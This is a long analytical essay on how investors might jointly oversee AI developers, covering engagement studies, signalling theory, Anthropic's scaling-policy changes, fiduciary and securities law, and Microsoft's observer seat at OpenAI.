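Studies of ordinary companies offer better evidence on whether cooperation helps. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015) describes a study by Karakaş, Elroy Dimson and Xi Li of how one large investor pressed 613 American companies for changes between 1999 and 2009. The investor succeeded in 18% of 2,152 attempts. The rate was 24% on corporate governance and 13% on environmental and social matters, which are closer to AI safety because many of the benefits go to outsiders. Working with other investors or interested groups made success more likely, especially on environmental and social matters.

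Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2026) report in *Coordinated Engagements* that, in the earlier study, 45.2% of joint attempts on those matters succeeded, compared with 2.8% of solo ones. Some of this gap may arise because investors could find partners more easily when a company already seemed likely to give way.

Joint action can also protect members that do business with the company. *Collective Action and Governance Activism* (Doidge, Dyck and colleagues, 2019) studies the Canadian Coalition for Good Governance, which large investors founded in 2003. Its members' combined holdings in a company were four to six times those of the largest single institution. Two thirds of these holdings belonged to investors with reason to avoid offending managers, for example because they ran the company's pension fund. The coalition wrote to companies and met privately with their independent directors. Companies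 it approached were at least 58% more likely than others to adopt its proposals. A chip maker that would never criticise Anthropic alone might sign a joint letter because acting with others would give it some protection.

In a newer study, Dimson and colleagues examine how investors should divide the work. The study covers 31 projects run through the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network founded with United Nations support. In some projects, all the investors had equal responsibilities. In others, one or more lead investors researched the company and conducted the talks while the rest supported them. Across 1,077 attempts with a recorded result, the success rate was 72.6% with a lead investor and 32.8% without one. After allowing for differences between the companies and the groups of investors, a lead raised the chance of success by 23 to 31 percentage points.

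Dimson and colleagues tested whether projects with leads did better simply because they attracted better investors. They looked in the projects without leads for investors who resembled the leads elsewhere. Having such investors made no detectable difference, which suggests that someone has to hold the lead role formally.

The result needs some caution. PRI's staff, rather than the investors, chose the structure, but they introduced leads over time, so most of the projects with leads came later. A smaller advantage also appeared among projects begun between 2010 and mid-2012, when PRI used both structures. The measures of success differed too. In a project on employee relations, which had leads, success meant an improvement in a company's score. In a leaderless project on carbon reporting, the company had to move out of the bottom quarter of a ranking, which may have been harder.

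Most of the requests were also much cheaper to meet than a request to delay an AI model would be. For example, a company can publish its water use without giving up a product.

The investors held an average of only 0.06% of each company. Their share of a $100 million gain would be $60,000, so the rise in the share price can hardly explain why anyone agreed to lead. But Dimson and colleagues found that after investors had led a project, their annual inflows of money rose by about 8.9 percentage points relative to other participants, whether or not the project succeeded. A venture firm might value a reputation for careful oversight for the same reason. Amazon does not depend on clients' investment money and would gain much less from such a reputation.

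### Sharing the work at an AI developer

A levy on members would make the decision to monitor depend on their combined gain. With ten members at 4%, each would pay $500,000 and gain $4 million. A member would do better still by staying out while the others paid. The levy could be designed to take effect only if all ten signed, so that any member who refused would lose its own $4 million, but then any member could hold out for a discount.

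How members split the cost also matters. In a body made up of Amazon, Google, ICONIQ and Menlo Ventures, an equal levy would charge each member $1.25 million, more than ICONIQ or Menlo would gain. If they paid in proportion to their stakes, Menlo would owe about $170,000 and Amazon about $2.4 million, but Amazon might then demand votes to match. Altiorem's *A blueprint for best practice in investor collaborations* recommends pooled funding to sustain joint work and gives the investor coalition Climate Action 100+ as an example.

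The developer could pay for the monitoring instead, which would spread the cost over all shareholders, including those with no seat. A 4% owner would then bear only $200,000 of the $5 million. But the developer could cut the budget after an unwelcome report. A contract could prevent this by fixing the sum for several years and letting the members choose the staff.

With a paid secretariat, no member has to volunteer its own engineers, but PRI's experience suggests that this is not enough. PRI's secretariat took on research, coordination and monitoring costs, yet projects without a leader still succeeded only about a third of the time. Staff can discover that a model failed a test, but getting the developer to act may require a call from a member whose money or chips it needs.

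A rotating lead would settle who is responsible for monitoring. The body should appoint the lead from all its members, because if it asks for volunteers, each member may again leave the job to others. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that larger groups are more likely to do nothing even when only one of the volunteers has to perform the task.

Taking turns can also make monitoring worthwhile for small owners. A 4% member that led once in ten years would pay $5 million and gain $40 million over the decade, provided the others took their turns. It would still be tempted to skip its own year, particularly if its fund was about to close. Rotation also loses the experience each lead has built up. In the PRI projects, leads from the company's own country did better, especially where outsiders found information hard to get. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer is a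 member whose engineers already understand the models, and that member may well be a competitor.

Fewer seats would make monitoring more likely if each remaining member held more of the company. The table keeps the members' combined stake at 40% and the cost of monitoring at $5 million, and uses Diekmann's formula wherever a member could profit by monitoring alone.

| Members | Stake of each | Gain to each | Chance that nobody acts |
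|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | $4 million | 100% |
| 5 | 8% | $8 million | 56% |
| 4 | 10% | $10 million | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | $20 million | 6% |

The law firm Proskauer (2010) observes that fund managers use committee seats to attract money, so committees can grow too large to work well, and investors often negotiate a cap. A small body at Anthropic would have a more serious problem, because its natural members would be Amazon and Google, which have conflicts of interest. Pension funds would have fewer conflicts, but their stakes would probably be too small to justify the work unless somebody else paid for it.

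### Members that own part of a rival

Some investors own shares in more than one developer, as Microsoft and Sequoia do. This can strengthen or weaken their reasons to monitor, depending on how a disaster at one company would affect the others.

Suppose a member owns 4% of the developer and 4% of a rival, and monitoring would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster at the developer by one percentage point. If the rival would pick up $5 billion of business after the disaster, the member can expect monitoring to save it $4 million on its stake in the developer and lose it $2 million on its stake in the rival, a net gain of $2 million. But if the disaster would frighten customers away from both companies and cost the rival $5 billion, the expected gain is $6 million, and the member would pay for the monitoring alone.

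Google's position is more extreme because it owns all of its AI business. A $10 billion loss at Anthropic would cost Google $1.34 billion through its shares. If customers leaving Anthropic added more than that to the value of Google's own models, Google would gain overall, leaving aside its sales of computing to Anthropic.

Owning shares in both the developer and a rival could make a member more willing to accept a delay. Suppose postponing a release costs the developer $100 million, of which $80 million goes to the rival. A member with 4% of the developer alone loses $4 million. A member with 4% of each loses $800,000, because its stake in the rival gains $3.2 million. The public benefits only if the rival's model is safer than the one the developer held back.

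Such a member could also spread the cost of expertise. If the same $5 million team could monitor both developers and save each $100 million, a member with 4% of each would gain $8 million, more than enough to cover the team's cost. The developers would have good reason to refuse, since the team would bring knowledge of each company's unreleased models into the other's offices.

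## Why a young developer would invite oversight, and when it is believed

A developer that lets outsiders monitor it gives up some secrecy and freedom, so it will want something in return. A young company has a lot to gain from being trusted, because it has to ask investors for billions of dollars, suppliers for scarce chips and researchers for years of their working lives before it has a record of keeping its word. If oversight makes these people trust it sooner, the company may find the intrusion worthwhile.

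Economists have studied how new firms earn trust, mostly in lending and venture capital, where results are easier to measure than in AI safety.

### Earning a reputation

Douglas Diamond's *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* (1989) models lenders who can see whether a borrower repays but not how it invests. Some borrowers have only safe projects, some have only risky ones, and some can choose. Lenders can't tell them apart at first, so they charge everyone a high interest rate. A new borrower with a choice has no reputation to protect, and so little reason to avoid risky projects. As risky borrowers default and drop out, lenders offer the survivors lower rates. A clean record now saves a borrower money, so borrowers with a choice turn to safe projects to keep it.

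In this model, reputation restrains established firms much better than new ones. It also works slowly, and hardly at all for rare disasters. Suppose there are 50 careful firms and 50 careless ones, and a fifth of the remaining careless firms fail each year. After five years about 16 careless firms remain, so a survivor has a 75% chance of being careful. If disasters are rare and only 1% of the remaining careless firms fail each year, about 48 remain, and the chance is 51%. Five years without a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence that a developer is careful. Smaller incidents happen more often and are better evidence, provided outsiders hear about them.

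### Borrowing someone else's

A firm without a reputation can rely on its backer's, an effect called certification. Megginson and Weiss tested this in *Venture Capitalist Certification in Initial Public Offerings* (1991) by comparing 320 venture-backed companies with 320 similar companies without venture backing, all of which went public between 1983 and 1987. On the first day of trading, shares rose by an average of 7.1% for the venture-backed companies and 11.9% for the others. A first-day rise means the company sold its shares too cheaply, so the difference suggests that buyers demanded a smaller discount when a venture firm had vouched for the company.

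Venture firms may simply pick better companies, though. When Lee and Wahal allowed for this in a 2004 study of offerings from 1980 to 2000, they found that venture-backed companies had larger first-day jumps in share price, especially in the boom of 1999 and 2000. So the evidence that certification lowers the cost of raising money is mixed.

*Interorganizational Endorsements and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Ventures* (Stuart, Hoang and Hybels, 1999) found that young biotechnology companies with prominent partners and corporate investors went public sooner and at higher valuations. Much of the benefit seemed to come from the partner's status. A famous member of an advisory body could therefore raise a young developer's value without checking anything, which is a problem for anyone relying on that body.

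Megginson and Weiss argue that a backer's word is credible only if the backer would lose more from vouching falsely than it could gain. A venture firm repeatedly brings companies to market, so investors can punish it later if it vouches for a bad one. Amazon and Google also have valuable reputations, but not mainly for judging the safety of other companies' AI models, and they earn billions by selling computing to Anthropic. They could probably vouch more convincingly for Anthropic's ability to pay its bills than for its safety.

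A firm can also try to prove itself by producing results early. In *Grandstanding in the Venture Capital Industry* (1996), Gompers studied 433 venture-backed offerings and found that young venture firms took companies public sooner than established firms did. Their companies were nearly two years younger at listing, and the shares rose about 14% on the first day, compared with 7% for companies with established backers. The young firms accepted a worse price because they needed a visible success before raising their next fund.

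A young AI developer is under pressure to launch an impressive model before it asks for more money. A launch shows that the developer is capable, but rushing makes it less careful. Oversight might give it another way to impress investors. But if the advisory body consists of young venture funds, its members may be in as much of a hurry as the developer.

### What it costs to be believed

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) when an action can reveal something that words cannot. Applied here, accepting oversight shows that a developer is careful only if

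*C* (careful) < *V* < *C* (careless)

where *V* is the value of being believed and *C* is what oversight costs each kind of developer. Suppose being believed is worth $300 million, through cheaper capital and easier hiring. Oversight with real powers costs a careful developer $100 million and a careless one $500 million.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain from a body with real powers | $200 million | −$200 million |
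| Net gain from a body without powers that costs $1 million | $299 million | $299 million |

Only the careful developer would accept the body with powers, so investors could reasonably trust a developer that did. Either developer would happily set up the body without powers, so investors who understood this would not be impressed by it, and neither developer would get its $300 million.

Oversight costs a careless developer more than a careful one because the careless one has failures to hide. Both spend $100 million on staff time, delays and the occasional leak, but exposure of its failures would cost the careless developer another $500 million. If members have an 80% chance of finding the failures, its expected loss from exposure is $400 million and its total expected cost is $500 million. If the developer controls what members see and the chance falls to 25%, the total is only $225 million,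 and the careless developer will invite them in too. With these numbers, members need a better than 40% chance of finding the failures to deter a careless developer from inviting them. The access that evaluators get therefore affects whether anyone should believe the developer, as well as what the developer finds out about its own models.

The condition can also stop holding as the developer grows. If being believed becomes worth $3 billion, a careless developer will accept oversight that costs it $500 million. Accepting an advisory body whose powers stay the same therefore becomes weaker evidence each year that the developer is careful.

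### Two boards that collapsed

Google and Axon both set up outside boards to advise them on AI ethics. Neither board was made up of investors, but both show what happens when a company wants the credibility of outside advice but hasn't decided what the advisers can do.

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. It had eight members and planned four meetings that year. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Critics also objected to another member, Dyan Gibbens, because she ran a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, announced that he would not serve. Google ended the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met.

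Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more serious board. It met from 2018, published reports and paid its members. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. Axon gave up a possible product by following that advice, so by Spence's reasoning the decision was evidence that the board mattered.

In 2022 most of Axon's ethics board advised against a small police trial of Taser-equipped drones. Shortly afterwards, following the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced, without consulting the board, that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon had already paused the project by the time they announced their resignations, so the public objections probably had some effect. Axon replaced the board with one that, according to Schuett, Reuel and Carlier in *How to design an AI ethics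 board*, gives feedback on a limited number of products, with a focus on racial equity.

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of such a board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides, and its resources. They would often have a special committee with enough time and expertise appoint the first members. This might have helped Google avoid some of the trouble it had with its own appointments. They would let a member be removed only by a special majority and for a serious reason, never for an unwelcome decision. They also prefer indirect funding. Meta, for example, pays several years in advance into a trust, which funds the board that reviews Meta's decisions on what users may post.

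Schuett and colleagues' advice on legal structure matters most for credibility. A separate organisation with a contract is more independent than an internal committee, but a company that breaks the contract will typically have to pay compensation and can still do as it likes. Rights in the company's charter, or in a special class of share, are usually easier to enforce. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept a board this strong, and under the signalling condition that reluctance would make accepting one informative.

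They also think a board would be useful as a place for employees to report safety problems, but warn that other teams may check risks less thoroughly because they assume the board is doing it. Axon's board needed a rule that the company could not announce a product of this kind before hearing the board's advice. Neither a reporting channel nor a better appointment process would have helped much.

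### Lending a name without gaining influence

The nine people who left Axon's board could at least withdraw the credibility their names gave it. A member that has invested money may find it harder to leave, and outsiders may treat the investment as approval, whatever the investor privately thinks.

In an online discussion of Bostrom's open global investment model, one commenter described turning down an invitation to join Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion. The commenter did not want to suggest that starting another AI company was good for safety, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. The commenter said Anthropic had invited several people from communities that worried early about AI risk. It seemed to the commenter that Anthropic wanted their implicit endorsement, but the company may simply have approached people who already understood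 what it was trying to do.

Someone replied that the commenter could have invested and publicly said that this was no endorsement. One small investment would have made no difference to Anthropic's funding, and most investors would never have noticed who else took part. This seems right about the money but less convincing about the endorsement, because a disclaimer on a forum reaches far fewer people than a list of backers does. Although declining to invest turned out to cost the commenter a fortune, the motive was still hard to verify. When another participant asked for proof that safety had been the real reason, the commenter could point only to a comment from 2023. The commenter's impression of the safety views of Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, came from a private document Amodei had written, and the commenter had thought it improper to discuss those views publicly any earlier.

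Prominent members of an advisory body would have the same difficulty. If Apple or a large pension fund joined, the developer could mention its membership to customers and regulators for years, while the member's objections stayed in confidential minutes. A member could protect itself by insisting that the developer publish the body's powers and attendance, and by keeping the right to say publicly that it had objected, even if it could not give the details. If the developer refused these terms, it would probably be more interested in using the member's name than in getting its advice.

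### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has made more detailed safety promises than most developers, so its decision to withdraw one is a good test of how reliable such promises are.

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which linked levels of AI capability to the safeguards each would need. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in TIME.

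Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but found a wide range in which they did not. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. A RAND study had concluded that protecting models from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

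Competition mattered too. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training would not help anyone. If Anthropic stopped and less careful companies continued, it would lose its influence and its ability to study the most capable models.

A strict promise can also make a company's own risk assessments less honest. Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause.

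The promise had never been as firm as many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover a competitor that was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. They had doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and came to see the new version fairly positively because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. But they point out that an actual pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report in which the company admits to high risk while defending a release will attract much less attention.

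Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a roadmap of goals that it describes as public but not binding. One goal was to build an internal system that found ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Anthropic marked this goal complete in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* in October 2026, almost three months early. The company both set the goal and judged the result, though the achievement may well be real. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has largely replaced hard barriers to a release with arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

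The signalling condition explains why the original promise was weak evidence. A careless developer could also have made it, been believed for two and a half years, and withdrawn it just before keeping it became expensive. In the worked example, withdrawal would have to cost more than $300 million to deter this. Some people lost trust in Anthropic, but nine months later investors valued it at well over $1 trillion, so the lost trust does not seem to have hurt it much financially. This doesn't show that Anthropic was careless, because a careful company could have changed its mind for the reasons Anthropic gave, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference.

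### Promises that are harder to withdraw

Anthropic could change its policy because its own board had final approval. A promise is stronger if the company needs someone else's consent to weaken it. If Anthropic had needed consent from Amazon and Google in February 2026, they would probably have given it, because a pause would have cost them money. But Anthropic would at least have had to explain the change to them first.

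A body without a financial stake is a better place to put such a right, and Anthropic has moved slightly in this direction. According to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports since April 2026 and must approve the reviewers. The company must also brief the trust regularly. But these rules are in the same policy that Anthropic rewrote in February.

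What the developer promises also matters. A commitment to a procedure stays useful longer than a commitment to a particular safeguard for a model several years away, which can easily turn out to be impossible or useless. Williams and Freund suggest, for example, that Anthropic could have required board approval before it released models above a certain capability. An advisory body could ask the developer to promise it test results ten days before every release. Neither promise depends on predicting the technology, and a competitor's progress is a poor excuse for breaking either, so a developer could reasonably put both in its charter.

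### Does a large developer still need this?

Diamond returned to young borrowers in *Monitoring and Reputation* (1991). In that model, firms with middling reputations borrow from banks that monitor them. Once their record is good enough, they sell debt directly to the public without being monitored. Anthropic looks rather like a firm at this second stage. thezvi puts its cash at $131 billion, and the public bought its shares despite having little say in how it is run. Its prospectus mentions its purpose of benefiting humanity 42 times, according to L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and investors accepted the prospectus's warning that the company cannot assure them of achieving it.

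The company's reputation for care may still matter to others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees the same effect with customers. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but it is plausible because skilled researchers can choose between several rich employers. The reputation may also matter to regulators, particularly now that Amodei is asking for laws that would let them block dangerous models.

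On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to that work. In February it had dropped its promise to pause, but it still chose this delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial when leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that he called the resulting delays costly.

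*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, or roughly $90 billion at a valuation of around $1.3 trillion. Investors may have been reacting to the delay or to unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had found new ways to defeat encryption. But if they were rewarding the delay, a careless developer would gladly have announced one too, especially if its next model wasn't ready anyway. Someone with access to the company would have to confirm that the model could have been released.

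Amodei also wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Comparing the two figures gives a rough idea of how long Anthropic will wait while its competitors don't.

A large developer therefore still has reasons to seek outside confirmation, which its years without a catastrophe cannot replace. But it no longer needs any particular investor's approval, so it can offer weaker terms than a start-up would. Investors that want lasting oversight should ask for it early and secure it in terms the developer cannot easily change. Otherwise they may lose it when the developer goes public, as Anthropic's outside investors lost their board seat.

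## Duties and laws that bind members who hold stakes

Anthropic's outside investors lost their board seat when the company listed. The director they had elected, Yasmin Razavi, had a legal duty to serve the company and all its shareholders. A member of an advisory body would usually be free to serve only the organisation that sent them. But that organisation may also supply the developer, compete with it and trade its shares, and competition and securities law restrict what it may do with anything it learns.

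### Whom each kind of member serves

A company's directors owe it two fiduciary duties. They must take reasonable care over decisions, and they must be loyal, putting the company's interests ahead of their own and those of whoever nominated them. The 1983 Delaware case *Weinberger v. UOP* shows how strict the duty of loyalty can be. Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted the rest. Two Signal officers who were also UOP directors used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal, in which they concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. UOP's other directors never saw the study, and Signal offered $21. The court held that the two men owed UOP undiluted loyalty even though they also worked for Signal.

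A board observer generally owes the company no such duty. The leading case on how observers differ from directors is *Obasi Investment Ltd. v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2019), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. Tibet Pharmaceuticals sold three million shares to the public at $5.50 each without disclosing that the business it controlled had defaulted on a loan. The Chinese government froze the business's assets, a bank auctioned them, and the share price collapsed. Buyers sued several parties, including two observers chosen by the investment bank that handled the sale. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, directors and people "performing similar functions" can be liable for a misleading registration statement even if they did not intend to deceive.

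The company had warned in its own filing that the observers might "significantly influence" the board's decisions. The Third Circuit still held, by two votes to one, that their role was not similar enough to a director's. They could not vote, their loyalty was to the bank, and their terms would end automatically, with no chance for shareholders to remove them. The dissenting judge read the word "similar" more broadly than the majority did.

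This ruling gives advisers only limited protection. The court interpreted one section of one statute and looked only at how the filing described the observers. It also said that the title of observer would not have protected them if the filing had given them powers like a director's. If a developer's prospectus described an advisory body as able to block model releases, its members would have a weaker defence than the two observers had. Kramer Levin's *Avoiding Board Observer Liability Under Section 11 of the Securities Act* notes that lenders often negotiate for the observer role, but that the law on observers' liability is not well developed. Advisory board members may also be liable, although Mondaq's *Interesting Case on the Potential Liability of Advisory Board Members* says they are "thought to have less potential liability" than directors.

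A member of a fund's limited partner advisory committee (LPAC) can vote on listed matters, but the fund's contract usually does not require the member to consider any interests except those of their own institution.

Members of a creditors' committee in an American bankruptcy owe a duty to all the creditors the committee represents. A Justice Department official appoints them, usually from the largest unsecured creditors willing to serve, and the committee can investigate the bankrupt company and negotiate over its future. Suppose a bankrupt developer owes a chip maker $300 million. One buyer would pay creditors 60 cents on the dollar. Another would pay 55 cents but also give the chip maker a supply contract worth $100 million in profit. The chip maker would prefer the second offer, since it would recover only $15 million less on its debt. If it sits on the committee, it may not use its seat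 to promote that offer for the sake of the contract, although it can still vote its own claim as it likes.

| Position | Can vote on | May put their own institution first? |
|---|---|---|
| Director | All the board's business | No |
| Board observer | Nothing | Generally yes, within the terms of the contract |
| LPAC member | Listed matters, mainly conflicts of interest | Usually yes |
| Creditors' committee member | The committee's positions and actions | No, when acting for the committee |

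Organisations with money at stake will accept a duty to a wider group, as members of creditors' committees do. A developer could write a similar duty into its advisory body's charter. However, creditors join because they might otherwise lose their money, whereas Amazon can protect its stake in Anthropic without joining an advisory body. A duty to all shareholders would also do little for people harmed by a model, unless the charter extended the duty to them.

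Members' representatives also have duties to their own employers. An Amazon executive on the body would still owe loyalty to Amazon, whose directors owe loyalty to its shareholders. If the executive learned that Anthropic was about to need much less computing, Amazon would want to know before it built another data centre. The duty to an employer does not excuse breaking a confidentiality agreement or trading illegally, but it puts the representative in an awkward position. The agreement should therefore state exactly what representatives may report to their employers.

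### When influence becomes liability

A shareholder normally owes the company no duties and can vote and argue for its own interests. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, a shareholder that controls the company does owe it duties. Under a 2025 amendment, a shareholder counts as controlling if it has a majority of the votes, can elect a majority of the directors, or has at least a third of the votes together with managerial power equivalent to a majority owner's. Amazon and Google would not meet this test through their non-voting shares in Anthropic.

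Investors with smaller holdings can be liable for how they use their contract rights. In *Basho Technologies* (2018), a Delaware court found that a venture investor had used its right to block other financing and so forced the company to accept the investor's own harsh terms. The court held that the investor had controlled the company for that transaction and ordered it to pay damages. The 2025 amendment probably makes such control harder to prove against a shareholder with few votes. But an investor that knowingly helps directors breach their duties can still be liable, whatever its stake.

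A supplier that lends money to a developer could also become liable for the developer's debts if it directs the business. In *Gay Jenson Farms v. Cargill* (1981), Minnesota's highest court held Cargill responsible for the debts of a local grain company that failed owing 86 farmers about $2 million. Cargill had financed the company, bought most of its grain, audited it and kept recommending changes to how it ran its business. The company also needed Cargill's approval to pay dividends or take out a mortgage. The court concluded that Cargill had in effect been directing the business. The facts were unusual, and a committee that comments on safety tests every three months would have far less control than Cargill did. A supplier that financed a developer, approved its spending and told it which models to train might be much closer to Cargill's position.

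A developer could also impose duties on members by accident. Delaware law lets a company's charter transfer some of the board's powers to other people, who then take on the corresponding duties. A charter that gave the advisory body final approval over releases could raise the question of whether its members owe such duties, but a right only to be heard would not.

Members will ask for an indemnity, which is the developer's promise to pay their legal costs and any damages. An indemnity changes who pays, normally only if the member acted in good faith, but it doesn't remove a duty or make a lawsuit less likely to succeed. American regulators consider it against public policy for a company to indemnify people for some securities violations. If a catastrophe bankrupted the developer, its advisers could face lawsuits just as the indemnity became nearly worthless. Members should therefore want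 insurance from another company, and should check that it covers advisers as well as directors.

### Microsoft's seat at OpenAI

By 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and its exclusive supplier of computing power. It still had no seat on the board and no warning that the board would remove Sam Altman as chief executive that November. The fullest public account of the partnership is *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator.

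On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft heard less than an hour before the public did. Two days later Microsoft announced it had hired Altman to run a new research lab, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced his return and a largely new board. The CMA concluded that Altman might not have got his job back without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's executives and staff also contributed substantially. Microsoft was consulted on the new directors only through Altman and did not choose them.

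Microsoft then pushed for a place in the boardroom, according to Axios. OpenAI announced at the end of November that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer, although the CMA dates Microsoft's right to an observer to December.

Microsoft gave up the seat with immediate effect in a letter on 9 July 2024. It wrote that it had accepted the role while OpenAI was rebuilding its board, that the new board had made significant progress, and that it no longer considered the role necessary. Apple's plan for a similar seat, which would have gone to its executive Phil Schiller, ended at the same time. OpenAI turned to stakeholder meetings instead.

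Regulatory scrutiny was probably part of the reason Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board. American and British authorities were examining the partnership, and the European Union had said in June that it would take a fresh look. In ABC News' *Microsoft quits OpenAI board seat as antitrust scrutiny of artificial intelligence pacts*, the competition lawyer Alex Haffner said it was not hard to conclude that this scrutiny had heavily influenced Microsoft. He inferred this from the timing, and neither company has confirmed it. *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings* (Meyer, 2024) notes that European officials had already dropped an earlier inquiry after accepting that Microsoft had not taken control of OpenAI.

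Candor was a more ordinary problem. Meyer quotes a retired chair of a public company who doubted that a board could speak openly with customers or large shareholders in the room, but who saw no harm in meeting customers on a defined topic for a limited time. With both Microsoft and Apple present, OpenAI's directors would have been talking in front of two partners that compete with each other.

Giving up its observer's seat helped Microsoft's case, whatever its motive. The CMA later cited the loss of the seat as one sign that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had limits.

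### Competition law on shared directors and information

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American competition statute, bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. The rule exempts small companies and pairs that compete over only a small part of their sales. It applies without proof that the shared director passed on a secret or harmed customers. Authorities can also apply it to an organisation that sends different people to the two boards.

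Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT made the two companies more obvious competitors. It is less clear whether the law covers board observers, because Section 8 of the Clayton Act mentions only directors and officers. In January 2025 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce US competition law, argued in a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that a company should not be able to avoid Section 8 by sending an observer instead of a director. An advisory body is further removed from the board than an observer is, but if it approved important decisions, the same argument would apply to it more strongly.

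Developers and their cloud suppliers already exchange a great deal of information without any committee. For the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using confidential documents covering the period up to September 2024. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The companies had used these rights to different extents.

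Engineers who worked inside the other company also passed on information, and one company called them "the primary vehicle" for sharing technical knowledge. Some cloud companies received model specifications, development methods and revenue data. One planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and one document discussed the risk of a cloud company "cloning" its partner's research. In at least one case, the developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud, so the partner had to know about the release in advance, whether or not it sat on any committee.

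Heavy redaction makes it impossible to tell which company did most of these things. The FTC staff did not find that anyone had broken the law, but described the information flows as something to watch. Troutman (2025), a law firm, considered the study's significance uncertain because the Trump administration was changing the agency's priorities. The documents are still the best available evidence that a cloud company can learn more from its contracts than from an advisory body.

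### The British test of material influence

British merger law can apply to investments that fall well short of a takeover. It recognises three levels of control: material influence over a company's commercial policy, the ability to determine that policy, and a controlling interest. An investor that reaches any of these levels, or moves up from one to the next, may face a merger review. A review also requires either that the company have enough British turnover or that it and the investor together supply at least a quarter of some product or service in Britain.

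Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019. By the time the CMA opened its inquiry in December 2023, it was too late to review how Microsoft gained that influence, so the CMA considered whether the influence had since grown enough for Microsoft to determine OpenAI's policy.

At the start of the CMA's inquiry, OpenAI denied that Microsoft had even material influence over it. Later it told the CMA about Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of Microsoft using this as leverage, although the published decision redacts the details. The CMA examined Microsoft's investment, its supply of computing and its rights to OpenAI's technology, and found that Microsoft used its influence to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a proposed collaboration with a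 company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead.

But OpenAI had also raised money from others, made a deal with Apple and gained more freedom to buy computing elsewhere. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The inquiry had taken 15 months, and Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* notes that important parts of the partnership changed during that time.

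The regulator decided more quickly on Anthropic's partners. In September 2024 it decided that it could not review Amazon's investment, because Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million and the companies' combined share of supply was too small. It therefore did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence. In November it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic has grown so much since then that its turnover would probably no longer prevent a review if either partner gained new rights.

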